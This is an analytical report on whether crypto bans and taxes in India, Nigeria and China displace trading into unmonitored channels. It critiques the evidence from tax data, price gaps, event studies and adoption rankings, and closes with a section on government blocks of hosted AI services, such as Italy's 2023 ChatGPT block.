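|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Dec 2021 to Jan 2022 | None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Feb to Mar 2022 | Announcement of the taxes | 63 | 110 | 175 |
| Apr to Jun 2022 | Start of the 30% tax | 26 | 35 | 137 |
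| Jul 2022 to Jan 2023 | Start of the 1% deduction | 21 | 8 | 38 |
| Feb to 27 Dec 2023 | None | 9 | 5 | 52 |
| 28 Dec 2023 to 11 Jan 2024 | Notices to the nine foreign exchanges | 20 | 11 | 58 |
| 12 Jan to 18 Mar 2024 | Start of the website blocks | 17 | 12 | 71 |

Indian exchanges did better than foreign ones until the 1% deduction began, and then their relative volume collapsed. This suggests that the deduction hurt them far more than the 30% tax did, although few people had gains to tax at that point. Only 2% of users on Indian exchanges were in profit between April and June 2022, down from 50% before the announcement. Gautam and Sharma blame the taxes for the drop, but falling prices are a much more likely cause.

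These figures suggest that Indian trading in the first seven months of the deduction was 62% lower than if it had followed foreign trading, compared with 95% in the 2022 report. The estimates differ mainly because foreign volume falls by 79% here but by only 36% in the 2022 report, which used fewer exchanges and different months. The table may exaggerate the foreign slump, since it shows foreign volume 83% below its starting level in early 2024, even though bitcoin reached a record price that March.

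The effect looks smaller still when India is compared with Indonesia. According to CoinGecko figures that Avinash D. cites, trading on India's top four exchanges was 82.3% lower in January to May 2023 than a year earlier, and Indonesian trading was 76.6% lower. Indian trading was therefore only about 24% below the level it would have reached if it had fallen at Indonesia's rate. This estimate is conservative because the 30% tax was already in force for part of the base period.

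Tax receipts provide a check that does not depend on foreign exchanges. The 1% deduction on sales raised 5.1 billion rupees in the year to March 2025, according to finance ministry figures that Avinash D. reports. That implies about 512 billion rupees, or $6 billion, of taxed sales. Indian exchanges had been trading at an annual rate of $57 billion in January 2022, when bitcoin was much cheaper. The receipts leave out small sales, but monitored trading had almost certainly shrunk sharply.

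### How much of the lost trade went abroad

Gautam estimated in 2022 that $3.85 billion of trading had moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October. He based this on visits to the exchanges' websites, assuming that without the taxes, total visits would have kept growing as before and foreign exchanges would have kept their earlier share of Indian visits. He then multiplied the extra visits to foreign exchanges by the average amount traded per visitor on Indian exchanges.

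The weakness is that visits are a poor measure of trading. By Gautam's own count, visits to Indian exchanges rose by 56% between January and October, while trading on them fell by 97%. The visit figures are six-month averages, so they lag a little. People may have been checking prices, withdrawing money or looking at their losses.

If we take the $3.85 billion at face value, we can calculate a displacement rate. Indian exchanges handled $16.3 billion in those nine months. At January's pace they would have handled $42.6 billion, which gives a rate of 15%. If their trading had instead declined steadily in line with foreign exchanges, they would have handled about $34 billion, and the rate would be 22%.

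The same report also contains a much higher but weakly supported estimate, that Indians traded $9.67 billion on foreign exchanges between July and October alone. This would be about 81% of the trade lost in those months, before subtracting what Indians would have traded abroad anyway. Gautam collected data on 5,436 people advertising P2P trades in rupees, who had traded $366 million. He calls this a daily amount at one point, but multiplying the number of orders by their average size shows that it covers 30 days. Four months at that rate would come to $1.5 billion. The $9.67 billion estimate, more than six times as high, came from experts at two Indian exchanges who saw the sample.

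This uncertainty makes it harder to judge whether the tax reduced total harm. If 22% of the lost monitored trade moved to hidden channels, the tax would reduce total harm unless hidden trading was over 4.6 times as harmful as monitored trading. If 81% moved, hidden trading would have to be only 1.2 times as harmful to cancel the benefit.

In his 2023 report, Gautam estimated that 3 to 5 million users had moved to foreign platforms, assuming that Indians would otherwise have followed world trends. The data count app users and website visitors, so one person with accounts on three exchanges may appear three times. His main statistical analysis also counts people who switch twice, because it compares Indians on domestic exchanges with Indians on foreign ones. If each group starts with 100 users and 30 move to foreign exchanges, the groups end up with 70 and 130, a gap of 60, which is twice the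 number who left. Gautam acknowledges that the companies supplying the data partly estimate it, and that VPNs can distort it.

His best and most direct evidence is that Binance's P2P market handled 111 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion) between 11 May and 2 October 2023, 8% more than all trading on the Indian exchanges he studied. A P2P purchase is more like a deposit than a trade, since the buyer can then trade the coins many times on Binance without using rupees again. Much of India's remaining crypto activity was therefore almost certainly on foreign platforms by 2023, though nobody knows how much of it the tax had moved there.

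The Esya reports all recommend cutting the 1% deduction, usually to 0.01%, and the Indian crypto industry wants the same. The industry's trade body, the Bharat Web3 Association, supplied data for the 2024 report and helped with a survey for the 2023 one. In that survey, executives at seven Indian exchanges blamed the deduction for traders leaving. They may be right, but they would also gain from its repeal.

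### Blocking foreign exchanges, then registering them

India's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) collects reports of suspicious transactions. On 28 December 2023 it acted against nine foreign crypto exchanges, including Binance, KuCoin and Kraken, for serving Indians without registering. The government blocked their websites on 12 January 2024.

Some trading returned to Indian exchanges. CoinDCX reported a 2,000% jump in deposits immediately after the notices, but Gautam and Sharma found a smaller increase across exchanges. The typical number of depositors rose from 21% to 43% of its level before the taxes, and the amount deposited rose from 5% to 11%. Crypto prices were also rising, which would have attracted customers even without the notices.

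Gautam and Sharma nevertheless call the effect short-lived, because they estimate that P2P trading on Binance fell by only 5% and then rose to almost five times its level before the block. They could not observe this trading directly, so they multiplied each advertiser's number of trades by the midpoint of the smallest and largest orders the advertiser would accept. They then divided by 6.7, because the method had overstated the true volume by that factor in 2023, when Binance still provided data. *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* (2025) uses nearly the same method on the same platform, but its correction factor is 31. Because the correction is so unstable, the estimated fivefold rise is weak evidence that trading grew. If advertisers raised their maximum order size, the estimate would jump without anyone trading more.

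A later Esya study found that Indian visits to the nine blocked exchanges rose by 57% between January and October 2024, as reported in The Week's *Unwelcome regulations, high taxes push more Indians to offshore crypto exchanges* (2024). Many of these visits may have been legal rather than evasion, because two of the nine exchanges registered during that period. KuCoin had registered and started deducting the 1% tax in March, and Binance had registered by June, after a fine of 188 million rupees ($2.3 million).

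The same study found that visits to domestic platforms fell by 34%, according to ThePrint. Part of this decline was probably unrelated to tax, since WazirX stopped trading in July 2024 after hackers stole more than $230 million from it. *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* repeats the 57% figure for the blocked exchanges but reports that domestic traffic rose by 21%.

Registered exchanges, including Binance, must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the FIU. But in December 2024, Binance was still not automatically deducting the 1% tax, according to Avinash D. Its Indian business was therefore monitored for money laundering but largely not for tax. By March 2025 the FIU had registered 49 exchanges, only four of them foreign.

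Estimates of "offshore" trading include registered platforms as well as unregistered ones. *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* puts such trading at 4.88 trillion rupees (about $54 billion) between October 2024 and October 2025, and its summary puts Indian exchanges' share at only 8–10% of the total. The calculation starts with Binance's P2P market and scales it up using web traffic and Esya's survey of exchange executives. Much of the supposedly hidden trade was therefore on Binance, which had already registered. The reported annual growth of 85% is also too high, because the earlier figure covers only 11 months. The monthly average rose by at most 70%.

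The revenue claims are weaker still. The same report estimates that India has lost 363 billion rupees ($4 billion) in tax on gains. It assumes that 10% of trading is profitable, then taxes the entire sale price of those trades as if it were profit. Someone who buys a coin for 95 rupees and sells it for 100 owes 1.5 rupees, but this method would charge 30. The report also predicts that a deduction of 0.01% could make trading grow 32-fold. That number is not an estimate of how many real traders would come back, since it comes from Gautam and Sharma's hypothetical market maker, which pays 32 times as much tax at the lower rate because it stays in business.

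India has kept both the tax and the blocks. In October 2025 the FIU sent notices to 25 more foreign exchanges and called for their websites to be blocked. The 2026 budget kept the 30% and 1% rates and added penalties for failing to report crypto transactions, Avinash D. reports. In March 2026 the tax authorities added crypto to India's rules for exchanging financial information with other countries. Under an international scheme due to start for India in 2027, participating governments will collect data from their exchanges on foreign customers and share it with one another. That could make some offshore trading visible to Indian authorities without moving it back to Indian exchanges, though it would not cover exchanges in countries that don't join the scheme.

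### Nigeria opens its banks and bans P2P trading

In December 2023 the Central Bank of Nigeria allowed banks to open accounts for crypto companies licensed by the country's Securities and Exchange Commission. The central bank cited a worldwide move towards regulating such companies. International pressure may have contributed to the decision, since the Financial Action Task Force had put Nigeria on its list of countries with weak controls against money laundering earlier that year. Banks are still not allowed to hold crypto themselves.

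The change had little immediate effect because no exchange had a licence. *Regulating the Crypto Market in Nigeria* (De Luna Martinez and Kale, 2025), a paper for the IMF, reports that the SEC gave provisional approval to two local exchanges, Quidax and Busha, in August 2024. They were still the only two in May 2025. Customers who wanted to leave the P2P market therefore had few legal alternatives for most of the first year, and not many more after that.

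Meanwhile, Nigeria had a currency crisis. Banks ran short of dollars in late 2023 and early 2024, and small businesses and investors bought dollar stablecoins instead. P2P platforms displayed a market price for the dollar that differed, sometimes widely, from the official rate. The authorities believed that traders were using the platforms to speculate against the naira. In February 2024 they detained two visiting Binance executives, holding one for eight months, and in March Binance ended its naira services. That year the authorities also shut down other unlicensed global platforms and banned P2P trading. This reversed Nigeria's 2021 approach, which had cut off the exchanges and left P2P traders largely alone.

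De Luna Martinez and Kale say there is too little data to determine how far crypto contributed to the naira's fall. The authorities said about $26 billion had passed through the platforms from sources and users they could not properly identify. If this covers about a year, it is 44% of the $59 billion in Nigerian crypto transactions that Chainalysis estimated for July 2023 to June 2024. But Binance had identity documents for many of the users the government could not identify, so those users were not necessarily anonymous.

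Chainalysis's total for the year before was almost the same, even though the later period includes both the end of the bank ban and the action against Binance. Those events could still have had an effect. Bitcoin's price roughly doubled between the two periods and the naira lost much of its value, and either shift could have hidden a change. The totals also don't measure how much trading took place on platforms Nigeria could supervise.

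Trades of more than $10,000 make up 76% of the Nigerian crypto total in the paper's breakdown, although the paper describes most trades as relatively small. The 76% is probably a share of the money traded rather than of the number of trades. Either way, businesses and professional dealers seem to account for much of the activity, and they have the resources to look for the cheapest channel.

Nigerian officials can now see considerably more of the digital asset market than they could in 2021. The CBN and the SEC have units that monitor it, using records from registered local companies and daily Chainalysis estimates of money entering, leaving and moving within the country. The SEC relied on its own rules until March 2025, when the Investments and Securities Act 2025 gave it explicit statutory authority over digital assets.

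But regulators still see little of the activity outside the licensed exchanges. Nigeria's SEC admits that it struggles to identify foreign platforms that serve Nigerians, some of them from neighbouring countries, and customers can use VPNs to avoid detection. Nigeria has taxed crypto gains at 10% since 2023, but the tax authority depends on people to report their own gains, and De Luna Martinez and Kale say that most crypto users have avoided the tax. Officials may be able to see from daily blockchain totals that money is moving, but not who is moving it.

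One of the new rules, which requires licensed exchanges to keep their naira prices within 5% of the official exchange rate, could also drive trade away from them. Suppose the official rate is 1,500 naira to the dollar and the street rate is 1,700. A licensed exchange can pay no more than 1,575, so someone selling $1,000 in stablecoins there would get 125,000 naira less than at the street rate. In 2025 the two rates were close enough for the limit to do little harm, but in a new currency crisis it would penalise lawful trading just when people most wanted dollars.

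### Costs and habits

A bank ban, India's 1% deduction and Nigeria's price limit all make monitored trading more expensive, but they affect different people. As a hypothetical example, moving to a foreign platform might cost an Indian trader the equivalent of 5,000 rupees in time, worse prices and the risk of fraud. If she sells 10,000 rupees' worth of coins at home, the exchange withholds 100 rupees, and waiting for the refund might cost her 15. She would have to make more than 330 such sales before it was worth moving. A dealer reaches that number quickly and a casual saver may never reach it, but a bank ban shuts out even a saver who wants to buy only once.

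A tax like this can therefore displace most of the trading even if most traders stay, at least at first. India's losses went further because the departure of frequent traders raised costs for those who remained. The 30% tax may have given successful investors a separate reason to leave, since moving their trading abroad could hide their gains as well as avoid the deduction.

Habits formed during a ban could keep people on P2P platforms after it ends, since they have already learned to use them and found traders they trust. India's experience after 2020 is evidence against a strong effect. Its exchanges grew rapidly once they had bank accounts again, and P2P trading remained relatively minor until the government made the exchanges expensive to use. Nigeria is a weaker test because its traders had few licensed exchanges to return to, and many local companies had closed or changed their business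 by then. Traders there did have several years to form habits under the ban.

Governments can also try to make the monitored channel cheaper. Since August 2025, Indonesia has taxed crypto trades at 0.21% on domestic exchanges and 1% on foreign platforms, according to *Taxation of Digital Assets in India*. Indian law sets a 1% tax on both, but India mostly collects it from domestic exchanges. Indonesia's higher rate will keep traders on domestic exchanges only if foreign platforms collect it or the authorities can identify those platforms' customers.

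## What comparisons across countries show

Every estimate so far for Nigeria, India and China depends on a guess about what would have happened in one country without its ban. Studies that pool many countries should depend less on such guesses, because a boom or crash in bitcoin's price affects countries with and without bans alike. But these studies measure the world price of bitcoin, recorded volumes on exchanges, the gap between local and world prices, or a country's place in an adoption ranking, rather than displacement itself. Each of these measures can change for reasons other than trade moving into unmonitored channels.

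### How markets react to news of a ban

An event study compares what a market did around an announcement with what it normally does, and attributes the difference to the announcement. Auer and Claessens (2018), in *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, applied this method to 151 news items about crypto policy that Reuters reported between January 2015 and June 2018. For each type of news they estimated

ln(P₈ / P₋₂) = α + βR + ε

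where P₋₂ is bitcoin's price two days before the news, P₈ is its price eight days after, and R scores the news. For news about crypto's legal status, R is 1 if the news was good for crypto, −1 if it was bad and 0 on days without news.

In *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, Auer and Claessens (2020) estimate that bad news about legal status lowered bitcoin's price by about 16% over the ten days, compared with about 6% for tougher rules on exchanges or money laundering and about 5% for limits on crypto's links with regulated finance. General warnings to the public had no detectable effect.

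The 16% estimate covers bans as well as reports that a government would treat coins as securities or refuse to recognise them as currency. It also covers good news, such as a new law written for crypto. The 5% is even less relevant to the bank bans in Nigeria and India, since only 4 of its 42 events concerned banks. Most were decisions about coin offerings and stock-exchange listings.

The estimates are also less certain than they look. The regression has 1,272 daily observations, but each ten-day window shares nine days with the next, so there are only about 127 windows that don't overlap. Prices often began to move hours before the news came out. Auer and Claessens think the information leaked, which is plausible, but officials and reporters may also pay more attention to crypto when its price is already falling.

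Activity on the blockchain fell too. The analysis combined the three kinds of news into an index and compared the 30 days before an event with the 30 days after. Its coefficients imply that bad legal news that lowered bitcoin's price by 16% would have reduced the number of bitcoin transactions by about 21% and active addresses by about 19%. The dollar value of ether transactions would have fallen by 55%, though the margin of error runs from roughly 21% to 89%.

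These are worldwide totals, and they include transfers between private wallets. Trades on exchanges mostly stay off the blockchain, so if bad news had driven many people from exchanges to private wallets within a month, the number of transactions should have risen. It fell instead, which is some evidence against rapid, large-scale displacement. However, falling prices discourage trading everywhere, so much of the decline may have come from speculators in countries without bans.

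A fall in the world price also doesn't show what happened to trading in the country with the ban. As Auer and Claessens note, one government's decision may encourage others to follow, and traders may be pricing in those future bans. The price could fall by 16% even if everyone in the first country kept trading.

### Does trading leave the country?

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, looked for changes in trading within countries that had acted to regulate cryptocurrency. They matched dozens of regulatory actions with bitcoin and ether trades on 56 exchanges, covering China, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States, among others. Across hundreds of versions of the analysis, they found almost no sign that traders left or entered a country after it acted.

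*Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) concludes that fear of driving trade abroad should not be a leading concern for regulators, but its results are too imprecise to support this. The paper acknowledges that for some American events the 95% confidence interval includes both a complete halt to trading and an increase of more than 100%. These estimates therefore cannot rule out that a rule drove away half of a country's trade.

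They also say that a few countries have imposed "hard bans" that did affect trading. An event study could easily miss the effect of even a hard ban. Customers who learn that their exchange is about to close have to sell or withdraw, and trading in India jumped just after the banks' deadline in 2018. A study of the days around a ban might record no change, or a rise in trading, shortly before the market disappeared.

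Even a clear fall in volume would not have shown whether traders had cut back or gone elsewhere, as *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) explains. Telling the two apart would require data on where the same people traded afterwards, and the exchanges' volume figures do not identify individual traders.

Other event studies have produced different results. According to Dufouleur's literature review, Park and colleagues examined 16 regulatory events in much the same group of countries and found that trading volumes fell. With so few events in such a volatile market, the choice of dates and exchanges can determine the result.

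More recent work has the same difficulty. *Sentiment Without Structure* (2026) estimates that enforcement actions by regulators lowered crypto returns by 11.1% on average, with a confidence interval from −31.0% to +10.7%. The average for technical failures was −7.6%. The study takes the lack of a significant difference as a sign that markets respond similarly to both, but the interval for that difference runs from −25.3 to +30.9 percentage points, so the two responses could be very different.

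### What a local price reveals

A bitcoin is the same in every country, so its price should be the same too, after converting currencies. If it costs $10,000 in New York and the equivalent of $11,000 in Lagos, a trader can buy one in New York, sell it in Lagos for naira and change the naira into dollars, making $1,000 before costs. As more people do this, the extra supply lowers the Lagos price until the gap is too small to be worth trading on.

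If the gap lasts, something is stopping traders from closing it. They may be unable to bank the naira or turn them into dollars. A discount can last for similar reasons. When banks refuse to send money to exchanges, the exchanges lose buyers, and customers who want to cash out have to accept a lower price. Many can't sell their coins abroad instead because they have no foreign account to receive the money.

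Dufouleur used such gaps to study regulation. She recorded when crypto rules took effect in 28 countries and compared those dates with daily bitcoin prices in 22 currencies from September 2013 onwards. She measured the gap as the absolute difference between the local price, converted to dollars, and the US price, as a share of the US price, so a 10% premium and a 10% discount both count as 0.10. She then estimated how the gap changed as a country added each type of rule, controlling for permanent differences between countries, events that affected all of them in a given week, and local conditions such as inflation and capital controls.

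About 74% of each day's gap carries over to the next day. A rule that widens the gap by 0.9 percentage points at first therefore widens it by about 0.9/(1 − 0.74), or 3.4 points, in the long run. The table gives her estimates for one additional rule of each type, with long-run figures calculated this way.

| Type of rule | First effect on the gap, percentage points | Long-run effect on the gap, percentage points | Effect on the local price |
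|---|---|---|---|
| Partial bans, mainly on banks | +0.9 | +3.4 | −5.5% |
| Banking and payment rules | −1.3 | −5.0 | No clear effect |
| Securities rules | −0.3 | −1.1 | +1.2% |
| Sandboxes, where firms test products under lighter rules | −0.7 | −2.7 | +1.5% |
| Money-laundering rules | No clear effect | No clear effect | −5.7% |

An increase of 3.4 points is large, since the typical gap in her data is 1.5%. A second statistical model gives a smaller long-run effect for bans, 2.1 points. Both results fit the view that banks connect a local crypto market to the rest of the world.

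The finding about bans is fragile, though, because their effect on the gap disappears when Dufouleur analyzes them without the other types of rule. A reasonable explanation is that countries tend to add several kinds of rule over the same years. If the others narrow the gap, leaving them out would hide the widening caused by bans. But the result then depends on separating the effects of rules introduced close together, and her database contains only 13 bans. It has no Chinese or Nigerian rules. It includes India's bank ban, but she left the rupee out of the main price sample because its data started too late.

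Some of the prices also look wrong. Twenty currencies, including the Australian and Canadian dollars, have a gap of more than 400% at some point. Australians could have bought bitcoin from an American exchange, so they probably weren't paying five times the American price. The quotes were more likely faulty, perhaps in the dollar benchmark. Her weekly adjustment should remove much of any error that affected all currencies at once, but not errors in a single currency.

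Governments may also ban crypto because their markets are already under strain. If a currency crisis widens the price gap and alarms the central bank, the ban and the gap will appear together even if neither caused the other. A discount does not always indicate a restriction. Dufouleur points out that in the United Arab Emirates, the local price dropped below the dollar price in 2023 after a lightly regulated zone for crypto companies was announced.

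Her price data suggest that bank bans make the open local market worse for the people still using it. The data cannot show that bans send traders to more permissive countries, as she concludes, because the local price falls when buyers leave, whether they have moved to a foreign exchange or lost interest in bitcoin.

### Premiums on a peer-to-peer platform

Exchange prices are of little use for studying countries where most trading is peer-to-peer (P2P). *What Do Bitcoin Premiums Measure?* (Niu, 2024) therefore calculates premiums for 80 currencies from 40.8 million trades on LocalBitcoins, from January 2017 until the platform closed in February 2023. The study tests the effect of currency restrictions rather than crypto bans, so it can help check whether a premium in a country like Nigeria is due to its crypto ban.

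The average premium was 11% in countries that combined capital controls with a managed exchange rate, and 1% elsewhere. A few extreme cases account for most of that difference. The median premium was 168% in Iran and 58% in Ethiopia. Across all weekly observations, the median was −0.6% for the restricted group and −2.3% for the rest, a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

In Nigeria, the premium became persistently positive around 2018, three years before the central bank told banks to cut off crypto traders. It grew after July 2020, when banks short of dollars limited customers' foreign card spending to less than $100 a month. Anyone who looked only at prices after the 2021 order might easily have blamed the ban for the large premium.

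Much of such a premium may reflect an overvalued official exchange rate rather than anything specific to bitcoin. Suppose the official rate is 400 naira to the dollar, but people can buy dollars only at 480. If bitcoin costs $10,000 abroad, it will sell for about 4.8 million naira in Nigeria. At the official rate that is $12,000, a 20% premium, although Nigerians who pay the street price for dollars are paying the world price for bitcoin. Niu finds that higher premiums tend to precede falls in the official exchange rate, as one would expect if they partly reflect an overvalued currency. Dufouleur also converts prices at official rates, so the same distortion could affect the gaps she finds.

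Argentina shows that a government can push people into peer-to-peer markets without banning crypto. After it restricted purchases of foreign currency in 2019, average daily trades on LocalBitcoins rose from about 140 to 382, and they passed 800 by mid-2020.

Niu also finds that when exchange rates become more volatile, P2P prices respond much more than trading volumes do. Local sellers apparently have a limited supply of coins or limited willingness to take the risk, so buyers bid up the price. If a ban sends customers to P2P markets faster than sellers can serve them, some of the displaced demand will raise prices rather than trading volumes. Volume figures alone would then understate how many people tried to move to P2P markets, although those who were priced out did stop trading.

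### Adoption rankings and "ineffective" bans

The Atlantic Council cites a weak correlation between adoption and restrictiveness as part of its evidence that bans are ineffective, but the correlation could be weak even if bans work well.

Suppose that in one group of countries inflation is high and 20% of people would use crypto if it were legal, while in another group prices are stable and 8% would. Governments in the first group, worried about money leaving the country, ban crypto and reduce its use by 60%, to 8%. Governments in the second group don't ban it. Adoption is now 8% in both groups, so its correlation with bans is zero, even though the bans prevented most crypto use in the first group. If the bans had reduced use by only 40%, adoption would be 12% in the countries that had them, and bans would appear to increase crypto use.

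The Council chose countries for the size of their economies or their high crypto use, which makes this worse. A small country whose ban nearly eliminated crypto would be unlikely to qualify, so the sample tends to overrepresent failed bans.

The adoption figures are Chainalysis estimates, which are probably least reliable where a ban gives users a reason to hide. *Evaluating crypto regulation stringency and its impact on digital asset market adoption* (Ivasenko, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's 2025 index ranks 151 countries on several kinds of transaction volume, adjusted for income and purchasing power. Because the same number of dollars counts for more in a poor country, Bangladesh's rank of 13th does not mean it has the world's 13th-largest crypto market. A ranking also cannot show whether total use has fallen.

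Ivasenko and colleagues tried to allow for differences between countries. They scored 61 countries from 0 to 1 on a "stringency" index built from 16 questions about crypto law, and compared the scores with the Chainalysis ranking of crypto adoption. Without controls, the relationship between stringency and adoption was slightly negative and statistically insignificant (a coefficient of −0.068). The coefficient became +0.287 after they controlled for income, internet access and the quality of institutions, and +0.393 when they also separated out countries under the European Union's crypto law. By that last estimate, a country scoring 1 would rank about 59 places higher than an otherwise similar country scoring 0.

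Income explains the change of sign. Poor countries tend to have few detailed crypto laws and to rank high for adoption, partly because the ranking adjusts for income. Comparing all countries therefore makes regulation appear to reduce adoption. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more rules have more crypto use.

The authors take this as evidence that strict regulation does not drive crypto away. But their index mostly measures how complete a country's crypto rules are. Countries earn points on the first question if individuals may legally hold and trade crypto, so an outright ban lowers a country's "stringency" score. Bangladesh scores 0 and China 0.35, while France, Italy and Spain share the top score of 0.975.

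On this reading, countries with licensing, tax and consumer-protection rules have more adoption than similar countries without them. This is compatible with bans reducing adoption, the opposite of what the Atlantic Council infers. But it is weak evidence for either conclusion, because the low scorers include countries such as Peru and Jamaica, which simply have few crypto rules. A better test would score bans and missing rules separately.

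The index also records laws on paper. Nigeria scores 0.783, the same as the United States and South Korea, although it had licensed only two exchanges by May 2025 and had banned P2P trading. Ivasenko and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure enforcement, and that high adoption may lead governments to write more rules, rather than more rules leading to higher adoption. With a single year of data, they cannot tell which came first.

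In a September 2023 paper for the G20 group of major economies, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, nevertheless warned that blanket bans are costly and technically demanding to enforce. They argued that bans increase the incentive to evade the rules and can push activity into other countries. These are good reasons to expect some displacement, but a government can't use them to estimate whether it will be 5% or 80%. Under the harm formula introduced earlier, that difference can decide whether a ban is worthwhile.

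### Coin offerings after the Chinese and Korean bans

South Korea and China both banned initial coin offerings, or sales of new tokens, in September 2017. In *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker studied what happened in up to 108 other countries. They counted offerings in each country and quarter from 2015 to 2019, using a listing site where reviewers rated projects from 1 to 5. They then estimated the trend before the bans, any jump immediately after them, and the trend from then on.

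They find that the bans increased the number of offerings elsewhere by 83% in the next quarter, after which the number fell by 21% a quarter. At that rate, the gain would have disappeared within a year. The number of lowest-rated projects rose by 133% and then fell by 45% a quarter, while the number of highly rated projects changed little. The amount of money raised did not jump, so the additional offerings seem to have competed for the same investors.

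Bellavitis and colleagues argue that the 83% increase came from entrepreneurs in other countries who expected their own governments to act next and hurried to raise money first. In their account, the rushed projects were mostly poor because careful ones take time to prepare, and in the longer run the bans made coin offerings seem less respectable everywhere. If they are right, most of the increase was not displacement, because the people launching the offerings had never been subject to the bans. But the increase could also have come from Chinese and Korean projects moving abroad. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because they give each project's location but do not show whether its founders had come from China or Korea.

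They also cannot separate the effect of the bans from that of other events at the time. The study treats every country as affected from the same quarter, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Bitcoin reached about $20,000 in the last quarter of 2017, just after the bans, and the long decline in offerings that followed coincided with bitcoin's crash. The study controls for bitcoin's price, internet searches and news coverage, but a worldwide bubble would produce much the same rise and fall without any bans. The number of offerings had also been growing very fast before September, so the estimated jump depends heavily on what is assumed about how that growth would have continued.

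Comparing countries that have close ties to China with those that have distant ties would be more convincing. If projects were relocating, offerings should have risen most in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong, where Chinese exchanges also moved. If entrepreneurs feared bans at home, offerings should have risen most where governments seemed likely to follow China's example.

### How a ban can shrink a market and move it

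Auer and Claessens observe that when China hinted at strict regulation in early 2017, bitcoin trading shifted towards other Asian currencies, and Borri and Shakhnov found the same. Yet on average, bad regulatory news reduced bitcoin's price and the number of transactions worldwide. Both findings can hold because some people move their trading while others stop.

Trading abroad can also increase even if nobody moves their trading there. A ban does not destroy coins, so when people in the banning country sell, someone else has to buy. Suppose 1,000 Chinese owners each sell one bitcoin, directly or through dealers, to buyers in Japan, and then give up crypto for good, as their government wanted. Japanese exchanges record 1,000 extra trades, and the world price falls a little because the new owners wanted a discount. Measuring displacement by the rise in Japanese volume would wrongly count all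 of those trades.

The extra volume in this example should fade once the coins have changed hands, whereas traders who have moved will keep trading on the foreign exchanges. The 30 days after an announcement are too short to distinguish the two. A study would need to follow volumes for many months and compare them with volumes in countries that were equally exposed to the price of bitcoin but had less contact with the country that imposed the ban.

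## Blocking access to hosted AI services

Some governments and companies have already cut people off from AI services, so researchers can study displacement in AI without relying on the comparison with crypto. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not offer it in China, Russia or Iran at launch. In June 2026, a US order led the American AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide for almost three weeks. These were all hosted models, so the blocks could take effect within hours. Controls on chips, or a ban on models that people have already downloaded, would work much more slowly.

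### What the provider can see

Every request to a hosted model passes through its provider. With Claude Fable 5, for example, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for dangerous cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If they detect any, they block the request, tell the user and pass it to an older, less capable model. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse.

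This monitoring may drive some customers away even without a government ban. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that keeping the data "carries real costs for us with customers". A company that cannot let anyone store its code, for example, has a reason to leave.

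The table shows who can observe a user after a block.

| Where the user goes | Who can read the requests | Who may know the user's identity | Who can refuse a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same service, with a disguised location | The provider | The provider, in part | The provider |
| Same service, through a reseller | The provider, and perhaps the reseller | The reseller | The provider or the reseller |
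| Another company's hosted model | That company | That company | That company |
| A downloaded model | Nobody else | Nobody else | Nobody else |

When a customer switches to a reseller, the provider can still read the requests and refuse dangerous ones, but it no longer knows who is sending them. If the customer switches to a downloaded model, the provider can no longer read or refuse the requests. Switching to another hosted service may not hide the activity at all if that service is also subject to the government that imposed the block.

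### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. Two economists compared Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, using public activity records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of their work, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The 50% figure is widely quoted. It is based on data from 8,193 users, of whom 1,786 were Italian and the rest Austrian or French.

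The 50% fall applies only to releases, the finished versions of a program that others can download, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. The sample included about 960 such Italians. About 23 of them published a release on a normal day, and about 12 fewer per day did so during those two days. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to a fall of roughly 90%. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an organisation.

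A year later the economists replaced that paper with a larger one that no longer reports the drop. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before the block and four after. It found no significant overall effect on output. On a typical day 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 4% in that share.

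Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. Experienced users closed fewer issues, which are reported bugs and other open tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, though they acknowledge it may simply have been a distraction. Both explanations concern the ChatGPT of early 2023. Programmers now depend on much better tools, so the result is a poor guide to what a similar block would do today.

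Output is also an indirect measure of displacement, because it would have stayed the same if programmers had bypassed the block immediately, if they had switched to GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant that was still available), or if ChatGPT had not mattered much to their work.

Both versions therefore also looked at interest in VPNs and similar tools. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google's index of searches about VPNs in Italy was 52.2 points higher than the other EU countries' data would have predicted. Google sets the index to 100 on the busiest day of the period, so the excess was about half of the peak search level. The excess faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week.

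Searches could have faded because people had found a VPN or because they had lost interest. Data on Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, come closer to measuring behaviour. One kind of connection to Tor rose by about 9% in Italy that week, while the more common kind barely changed. Some Italians evidently got round the block, but nobody counted how many ChatGPT users the country had before the block or how many gave up, so a displacement rate can't be calculated. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid tools for bypassing blocks on work computers. Some employees may therefore have lost access to ChatGPT at the office while still using it at home.

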